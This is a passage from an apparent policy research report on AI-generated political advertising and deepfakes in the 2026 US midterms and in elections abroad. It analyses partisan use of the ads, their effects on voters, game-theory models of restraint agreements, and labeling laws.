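The clearest cases of rivals trading AI videos were between Republicans. Paxton and Cornyn traded them before the Texas runoff. In Kentucky, deepfakes attacked both Massie and Gallrein in a primary that Massie lost and that drew $33 million in advertising. The Texas Tribune reports that in a Texas state House primary, Kat Wall ran a parody that used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to present her opponent, Angelia Orr, as a friend of foreign adversaries.

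Candidates in a primary compete for the same voters, so they face the same tolerance for AI. Once one candidate has used a deepfake without losing support, rivals have little to fear from doing the same. The White House's digital staff also helped make AI imagery normal for Republican campaigns, with AI posts that promote Donald Trump and mock his critics, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

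Democrats can't have provoked much of the growth, since they had paid for only about six of the ads the project had found by May. The pattern looks more like the self-reinforcement Leonard and colleagues found in the congressional parties than a reaction to the other side.

Even when Republicans attacked each other, they often linked their targets to Democrats. The videos of Cornyn and Massie both paired them with Democratic congresswomen. In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. AI has also let Republicans place their opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

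These ads remind Republican voters whom they dislike, and they can work without changing anyone's view of a policy. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing more hostile posts from their own side made people cooler toward the other party. A primary between two Republicans could therefore raise affective polarization without any Democrat taking part, although nobody knows whether these ads did.

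### The attacks on James Talarico

The best-documented series of AI attacks in a general election took place in Texas, where James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, ran against Paxton for the Senate. The first were AI cartoons that Cornyn posted while he was still in the race, showing Talarico as "Taxula", a vampire clutching a tax bill. Cornyn also depicted two other Texas Democrats, Beto O'Rourke as Frankenstein's monster and Colin Allred as a witch.

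The ads became realistic after Talarico won his party's nomination in early March. On March 11 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which he appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and read old social media posts aloud, pausing to agree with them. Talarico wrote the posts but never filmed the video. Reuters (2026) noted that the label "AI-generated" was in small type in a lower corner.

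In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI ads within several days. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews' in *The Sound of Music* and sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring". In another, he is a disheveled street preacher, and a mother steers her children past him. A third shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for cheering men with guns. Around the same time, the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what seemed to be a female Talarico.

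Tuquero checked the ads against Talarico's record. Talarico had said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. He had also said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, which the song contradicts. Later in the campaign, Paxton's own ad showed Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God was nonbinary and created six genders. The ad drew on real remarks by Talarico, Dale Leal writes, and a notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in.

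This mixture makes the ads hard to answer. Talarico couldn't call the welcome mat phrase a fabrication because he had used it, so an accurate reply had to include the missing half of his sentence. That reply takes longer than the attack and repeats it. On the cancellation view, a rival with equal tools supplies the missing context, but AI doesn't make that context shorter or more entertaining.

Paxton's campaign bought very little advertising. Between Labor Day and September 27, advertisers spent over $112 million on the race, and outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of it, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) found that advertisers spent another $96 million over the next two weeks, of which only 27 percent supported Talarico. In Skaperdas and Grofman's model, a candidate who attacks loses some supporters.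 A nonprofit has no voters to lose, and people who dislike its ad may not hold the candidate responsible. Outside groups can therefore attack more harshly than the candidates they help, with or without AI.

Talarico had said he would keep AI out of his own advertising. His campaign responded to the June ads through a spokesman, who said Paxton and special interests in Washington were distorting Talarico's likeness because they couldn't rely on facts. Democrats elsewhere also treated AI ads as proof that Republicans don't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post passage in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

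The response to the AI attacks was an ordinary charge about the opponent's character, which could still feed a spiral of hostility. A Democrat who hears all autumn that the other side is lying has a new reason to dislike it, however the original ad was made. General-election ads in federal races discussed government ethics more than in any other cycle from 2012 on, and the Wesleyan Media Project found the theme much more often in pro-Democratic ads. Anger about deepfakes is at most one of many reasons for that.

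### Why most Democrats held back

Some of the reasons had little to do with strategy. Axios reports that Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, and that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini.

The party also expected a backlash. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters said making an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said was unacceptable, and 84 percent objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. In a March Marist University poll, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Some Republican operatives also feared a backlash, telling Axios that voters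 might dismiss the ads as AI slop or decide that the people behind them were dishonest.

In the Tullock contest example, the second campaign had a strong motive to adopt AI, but the example assumed that AI cuts the cost of a message tenfold, which isn't realistic for a television ad. By October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 on showing each AI ad. If a conventional version cost $50,000 more to produce, switching to AI would pay for about 8 percent more showings. That gain would disappear if voters' dislike of AI made each showing about 7 percent less persuasive. AI could save a larger share of the cost of online posts, because production can be most of what they cost. The calculation also leaves out AI's ability to create scenes that no campaign could have filmed, which may be its main attraction for campaigns willing to use such scenes.

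Abstaining can also be an active strategy. Democrats can convincingly accuse Republicans of faking ads only while they mostly don't do it themselves, and the accusation becomes more convincing as Republicans run more fake ads. Democrats would then respond to more Republican fakes by running fewer of their own, which is a negative reaction rate in Richardson's equations. If the Republican rate is 0.9, the Democratic rate is −0.5 and the other settings stay at 1, Republicans settle at a volume of about 1.3 and Democrats at about 0.3, compared with 10 each when both rates were 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, but for any values, the race can't escalate without limit if one side's rate is negative, however strongly the other side reacts.

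It is hard to tell this strategy from reluctance. The difference matters for future elections because a party that abstains to gain from the contrast will continue as long as the contrast wins votes, while a party that abstains because its consultants are uneasy may start using AI once they are used to the tools. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that Democrats also planned to seek a law banning or restricting AI in ads if they won big in November, which suggests that they didn't want to rely on one-sided restraint.

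Not every Democrat avoided AI. In December 2025 Crockett, who was running for the Senate nomination that Talarico won, posted a cartoon in which she appears as a baby and accuses "Baby Trump" of rigging Texas elections. In February she released an ad that ends with her in a large crowd. Google's detection tool attributed that image to Google's own AI, and critics on social media objected to the artificial supporters. Her campaign replied that the ad had taken hundreds of hours of craft and union labor, but did not say whether it had used AI. A Democrat could therefore draw criticism even for a fairly harmless use of AI that deceived nobody about an opponent.

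The restraint also didn't extend to advertising in general. In the second half of September, broadcast stations aired 131,000 spots for Republican Senate candidates and 87,000 for Democratic ones. Over the next two weeks, they aired 146,000 and 122,000. Both sides advertised more, and the Democrats, who had been behind, increased faster. This looks more like mutual escalation than anything in the AI counts does, although campaigns advertise more as election day approaches regardless of what their rivals do.

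### Uses that voters don't see

The parties differed much less in their consultants' use of AI than in their AI ads. In a spring survey by the consultants' association, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic consultants used AI daily, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 for AI ads. Across both parties, 83 percent used AI at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Greenwood lists drafting scripts, analyzing data and writing fundraising emails among the common tasks. Daily use could mean anything from correcting grammar to planning a campaign, so these surveys are better evidence of wide access to AI than of equal effort.

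The Republican Senate committee used AI to identify new small donors, according to Axios, while the Democratic National Committee used Gemini for coding and data analysis. Fundraising deserves more attention than it gets in the debate about deepfakes, because the appeals go almost entirely to a campaign's own supporters. Even if both parties use AI equally well to raise money, their appeals don't offset each other, because they reach different audiences. If alarming descriptions of the opponent bring in more donations, both parties have a reason to write them.

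Republicans also tested messages on artificial voters. The company Aaru builds pools of AI agents to resemble the electorate of a particular area. A campaign can poll the agents about a candidate or have them predict how people would respond to an ad, faster and more cheaply than with a conventional poll. Users praised the results. But in Chuang and colleagues' comparison, artificial participants' opinions shifted far more readily than those of the people they represented, so a campaign may overestimate how persuasive its ads are.

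Such testing may also favor hostile messages. El and Zou's simulated voters preferred statements that named an enemy. If Aaru's agents respond similarly, a campaign that screens fifty drafts will tend to pick a harsher one, even if nobody on the staff wanted a harsher ad and the opponent has said nothing. Both parties' ads could become harsher in this way independently. Because this testing leaves no public record, the midterms provide no evidence on whether either party's did.

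### Whether the ads moved votes

After the election, Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, asked whether the money had been well spent. One of her examples is Steve Hilton, who appeared in an AI ad as a gladiator before a cheering coliseum and lost the race for governor of California. Such defeats don't show that AI ads failed to sway voters. No Republican has won that office since 2006, and Hilton might have done worse without the ad. Paxton's victory over Cornyn in May doesn't show that AI ads work either, because both candidates used them.

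Comparing all the candidates who used AI with all those who didn't would also be misleading. In Skaperdas and Grofman's model, trailing candidates attack more. If candidates use AI mainly for attacks, many of those using it will be candidates who were going to lose anyway, and their AI ads will look less effective than they were.

The likely effects of AI ads are too small to detect in an election result. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's data, one extra television ad per person shifted the margin by about 0.023 points. If a typical voter saw ten AI ads from one side, each twice as effective as an ordinary ad, the margin would shift by about 0.2 points more than with ten ordinary ads. Ads may matter more in races less prominent than a presidential election, but even an effect several times as large would be smaller than the usual polling error. In Texas, Republican advertisers also outspent Democratic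 ones by nearly three to one in early October, so the effect of deepfakes on the vote there can't be separated from the effect of money.

A randomized test of the ads would be far more informative, but the public evidence doesn't include a good one. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the closest available, an advertising study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. This gives reason to doubt that AI makes ads better, but, as candidates who run negative ads have long assumed, viewers can dislike an ad and still absorb its message.

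Anecdotes about backlash support the same conclusion but don't settle it. In a Republican runoff in Alabama, Wes Allen ran an ad in which an AI raccoon, claiming to be the pet of his opponent John Wahl, accused Wahl of using a fake ID. Viewers widely denounced the ad as creepy, and it failed to catch on. By contrast, a Republican group's ad in Ohio showed a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate, overstaying his welcome at a birthday party and pocketing a noisemaker. Shuham (2026) writes in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* that this ad impressed even seasoned political observers, but neither reaction is evidence of how the ads affected votes.

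Despite their large majorities, the polls on backlash are hard to interpret. People condemned videos that showed an opponent saying things they never said, but many of the midterm ads used real quotations in invented scenes, or obvious jokes. A voter could disapprove of deepfakes in general and still laugh at the vampire. The people who object most may also be those who would never have voted for the sponsor, in which case the backlash loses the sponsor no votes.

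### Hostility and doubt

The more important measure for polarization is how much voters' feelings about the other party changed after they saw the ads, compared with similar voters who didn't see them. Nobody has published such a comparison for the midterms. PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (2026) reported in late October that attacks were becoming more personal and more artificial, but both trends could have the same cause, such as a close election.

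A national survey before and after the campaign wouldn't help much, because AI accounted for so little of what people saw. By late June, the six Citizens for Sanity ads had been shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook, less than once for every ten registered voters in Texas, though some also reached millions of views elsewhere. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from people's feeds for a week and got only a small change in warmth. A handful of deepfakes over a whole campaign would therefore probably not change the average voter measurably, though a few heavily targeted people might react more.

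AI ads could also make voters stop believing real footage. Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried more about this than about voters believing fakes. A partisan who has seen a dozen fake videos can easily dismiss a real one that embarrasses her candidate by calling it fake. The harm wouldn't cancel out if both parties used deepfakes, because every convincing fake from either side makes that excuse more plausible. A party that avoids deepfakes keeps the number of fakes down, but voters can still doubt its real videos.

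## Elections in other countries and agreements to hold back

The Republican dominance of AI ads in the US midterms has parallels abroad. In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) used far more AI images than its rivals. In Canada's election the same year, AI images made up a larger share of posts by right-leaning social media users than of posts by left-leaning users. Elsewhere, rival campaigns have both used AI openly. Some countries have tried to limit every party's use of AI, by agreement or by law.

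### Argentina, India and Canada

The clearest case of two-sided use came slightly earlier, in Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe how both major candidates used AI to make memes that showed themselves as strong and their opponent as weak or out of touch. The campaigns either labeled this material or made it so obviously artificial that it would have fooled few people. Two-sided use therefore doesn't have to increase deception, but it could still increase dislike, because voters can enjoy an insult without believing the image is real. The memes alone don't show whether either candidate was reacting to the other.

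In India's 2024 election, campaigns made deepfakes of candidates, celebrities and dead politicians. Some of this was mudslinging, but much of it helped campaigns connect with voters, for example by translating content in a country with more than 22 languages. Flattery was also common. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, describes influencers giving the prime minister religious iconography or exaggerated muscles and putting him into a video of a dancing rapper. It calls such humorous or flattering portrayals "soft fakes".

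Two rival sets of soft fakes wouldn't necessarily offset each other. If each makes supporters feel warmer toward their own leader, the gap between how they feel about their own camp and the other camp grows, even if nobody comes to dislike the other side more.

Little of India's AI content seems to have spread widely. *Don't Panic (Yet)* found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in a sample of 2 million. But a count of viral messages misses AI material that a campaign sends directly to many small groups of voters.

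The best measurements come from Canada. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. The detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images. The rate was 9.2 percent for right-leaning users and 3.9 percent for left-leaning ones, which looks like another lopsided contest, although the figures for each platform change that impression.

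| Share of images that were AI-made | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6.4% of 27,306 | 9.7% of 51,764 |
| Bluesky | 2.0% of 36,903 | 1.7% of 3,096 |
| All three platforms | 3.9% | 9.2% |

More than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare on both sides. If left-leaning users had divided their posts among the platforms as right-leaning users did, about 6.2 percent of their images would have been AI-made, and the gap would have been about 3 percentage points instead of 5. On X, the right's rate was one and a half times the left's, a much smaller imbalance than in the AI ads of the US midterms. Ordinary supporters may be more evenly matched in their use of AI than parties are, although this compares posts in one country with paid ads in another.

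These AI images reached few people. On X they made up 7.9 percent of the images but drew only 0.5 percent of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 percent. Realistic fabricated scenes were an exception and drew more views than most other political kinds. Livernoche and colleagues measured posts and views, not opinions. Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded Canadians before the same election, but participants were paid to talk to them.

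### The case that AI mattered less than feared

Simon and Altay's central argument is that a message has no effect until someone sees it, and that voters' attention is already taken up. AI can produce more false stories, but anyone who wants them can easily find them, and a mislabeled photograph often works as well as a deepfake. Even messages that reach voters seldom change their choices. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

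The essay's evidence from the elections themselves is mostly counts of AI fakes and misinformation. Researchers found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the United Kingdom's 2024 general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms was AI-made. These counts are good evidence about fakes, but they leave out honest persuasion, such as an accurate, AI-written argument about taxes.

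In one experiment described in the essay, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Because the experiment removed both sides' ads at once, it tested their combined effect, which earlier sections called h. For ordinary online ads, h seems to be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues found a positive h for hostile posts, so the tone of the messages, or how many of them people see, probably matters more than whether a campaign paid for them.

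Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the change would have shown up, for example, as gaps between polls and results. This reasoning works when only one side uses AI, but if two campaigns each sway many voters and the effects cancel, the result looks the same as if neither had swayed anyone.

Much of the evidence is now old. The election counts come from 2023 and 2024, before US campaigns began spending heavily on AI-generated ads. Most of the persuasion studies in this report tested models of the GPT-4 generation, often with a single written message instead of a conversation. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability, and they were right about the amount of AI use.

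The essay has held up better on effects. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts the newer finding that chatbots persuade by providing a lot of information, but argues that researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbots and that people will learn to discount AI systems they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. Chen and colleagues' trouble recruiting voters for a conversation supports the first point, and the effect of warnings about ChatGPT's bias supports the second. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media will erode trust in all of them. That harm would accumulate across parties, like the doubt that deepfakes cast on real footage.

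### The German fairness agreement

On December 22, 2024, two months before Germany's federal election, six parties agreed on rules for the campaign. They were the center-right CDU and CSU, the center-left SPD, the Greens, the liberal FDP and the Left Party. The SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024) gives the full text, which covers much more than AI. The parties promised to avoid personal disparagement and deliberate falsehoods, including those that come from outsiders, and not to use fake accounts to hide their identity.

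Three of the promises concern AI and targeting:

- Every AI-generated image, video or sound recording carries an unmistakable label that viewers can't separate from the content.
- No party uses deepfakes to put words into a competitor's mouth.
- No party targets voters by sensitive traits such as religion or sexual identity, though broad demographic groups are allowed.

The agreement has gaps. AI-written text needs no label. The deepfake rule covers invented statements, so a labeled video of a rival reading out his own old posts would comply with it. The Republican video of James Talarico would have broken that rule only where it invented remarks in which he agreed with his own posts. Enforcement is also weak. A party that sees a violation raises it with the other party's managers, but the agreement sets no penalty and appoints no one to settle disputes.

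*Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (The Swiss Times, 2024) reports that the left-wing populist BSW refused to sign the agreement and that the AfD was not involved. The agreement, which rules out any cooperation with the AfD, therefore put no limits on the party that was already known for its AI images.

*A new face of political advertising?* (2025) examined Instagram posts by the major parties and their youth organizations in the six weeks before the vote. The AfD used considerably more AI images than the other parties. Most were photorealistic, many had no clear label, and the party used them mainly for emotional and ideological messages. The signatories mostly used AI where voters wouldn't see it. The Decoder reports that the SPD, Greens and Left Party used it as a writing aid, and that the CDU in North Rhine-Westphalia had a bot called "Conrad" that helped staff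 draft press releases and posts.

The other parties thus did not match the AfD's use of AI images, but the agreement explains little of the difference. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) counted 883 posts with AI content from far-right accounts since April 2023. AfD accounts published more than 50 in October 2024, two months before the other parties signed the agreement. The signatories may have acted as they would have without it. A better test would compare the change in each signatory's posts after December 2024 with the change in the BSW's, since the BSW could have signed but chose not to.

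### When restraint lasts

In a single contest, each party does better by escalating, whatever its rival does. Parties that expect to compete again can each agree to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose a party gets 5 if it escalates alone, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both escalate. Let δ be how much it values the next round relative to this one. Each party holds back until the other breaks the agreement, and from then on both escalate.

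Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Breaking the agreement now is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating for a party that values the next round at least half as much as this one (δ ≥ ½). A party that cheats gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 points and cheating 9. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 points and cheating about 5.7.

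Long gaps between elections reduce δ. If a party values each year at 0.9 of the one before, an election four years away counts for 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is still high enough to sustain an agreement. A candidate with the same patience but only an even chance of running again has a δ of about 0.33, which is too low. Agreements are therefore more realistic between parties than between candidates. Cornyn and Paxton had almost no future contest to consider, because their runoff would end one man's campaign.

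Only the prospect of the next election can give the parties a reason to hold back, even if each week of a campaign is treated as a separate round. Neither side has a reason to hold back in the last week, because no round follows it. Both sides can foresee this, so holding back the week before won't secure restraint in the last week, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

Hidden use is a bigger problem. Suppose a rival discovers cheating with probability q in each round, and the cheater continues until caught. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

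| Chance of discovery in each round | Lowest δ at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

A party with a δ of 0.66 will hold back only if its rival would discover cheating at least 52 percent of the time. A deepfake ad easily meets that test, because the sponsor wants people to see it. AI-written text and microtargeting probably don't, since a rival rarely sees what a party sends to one small group. Germany's rule against sensitive targeting is therefore more fragile than its rule against deepfakes. But a false accusation can end an agreement that nobody has broken.

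Outside groups lower the value of keeping an agreement. If allies of both parties keep attacking while the parties hold back, mutual restraint might be worth 2 instead of 3. The lowest workable δ is then (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, and the party with a δ of 0.66 breaks the agreement. Outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the Texas Senate race, so a pact between Paxton and Talarico would have covered only a small part of it.

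These payoffs are invented, and backlash could change them. If voters punish AI attacks so heavily that escalating alone is worth less than 3, a party will hold back without any agreement. Democrats in 2026 may have been in that position.

### Rules that bind both sides

A law doesn't depend on the rival retaliating, and it can also cover outside groups. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote.

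*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked for AI-generated text and images in the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased significantly, and campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. According to the paper's abstract, candidates in states with these laws did not use measurably less AI. According to its introduction, they used modestly less in federal races, but there was no such association in state and municipal races. Either way, the laws had at most a small effect on the total.

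That doesn't prove that campaigns broke the law. Nearly all the labeling laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so a candidate can legally write an entire website with AI without labeling it. Courts have not yet settled which uses the laws cover. Finance reports don't reliably show AI use either, because campaigns can list AI software together with other tools, and campaigns that use free tools have no spending to report. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that challengers used significantly more AI content than incumbents did, so a strict limit could favor politicians already in office.

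Since October 2025, the European Union has required political ads to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and which election the ad concerns. Campaigns need people's explicit consent to target them and may not profile people using sensitive data such as political views. But the people who consent to a party's targeting are likely to be its supporters, so the consent rule could concentrate targeted messages on them and widen the opinion gap.

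In August 2026, the EU's AI Act added a duty to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The AfD's unlabeled images date from before both sets of rules. Repeating the Instagram study at the next German election would show whether a legal duty works better on the party than the voluntary one, which it never joined.

Brazil had stricter rules for its October 2026 election, including a ban on deepfakes, mandatory AI labels, a 72-hour blackout and new duties for platforms, according to Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*. The best-known test of these rules involved a flattering deepfake. At the party's convention in July, an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro urged the audience to support his son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who was running against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The former president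 was serving 27 years for leading a coup attempt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, notes that the avatar got around a ban on his communication.

The electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish the senator. *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the majority reasoned that the video was for a private event before the candidacy became official, not an ad for public broadcast. A ruling like this shows every party which uses escape punishment, and rivals can then copy them. The close vote also suggests that even a flat ban leaves campaigns unsure what it covers.

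### What labels do to viewers

Labels don't seem to make AI arguments much less persuasive. Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people who knew they were talking with an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written policy message with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how far opinions moved.

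A sender who discloses AI use may still lose some trust, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found with chatbots. If both sides obey a labeling law, both face that risk. When only some sponsors comply, as in the midterms, viewers who have learned to look for labels may mistake unlabeled AI ads for real footage.

General warnings can do harm as well. In *The negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos without helping them spot fake ones. A label on a particular video is more precise, but it corrects only the belief that the scene took place. Most viewers of the ad showing Talarico singing in a dress probably knew he had never done so, and a label would not have made the song any less contemptuous.
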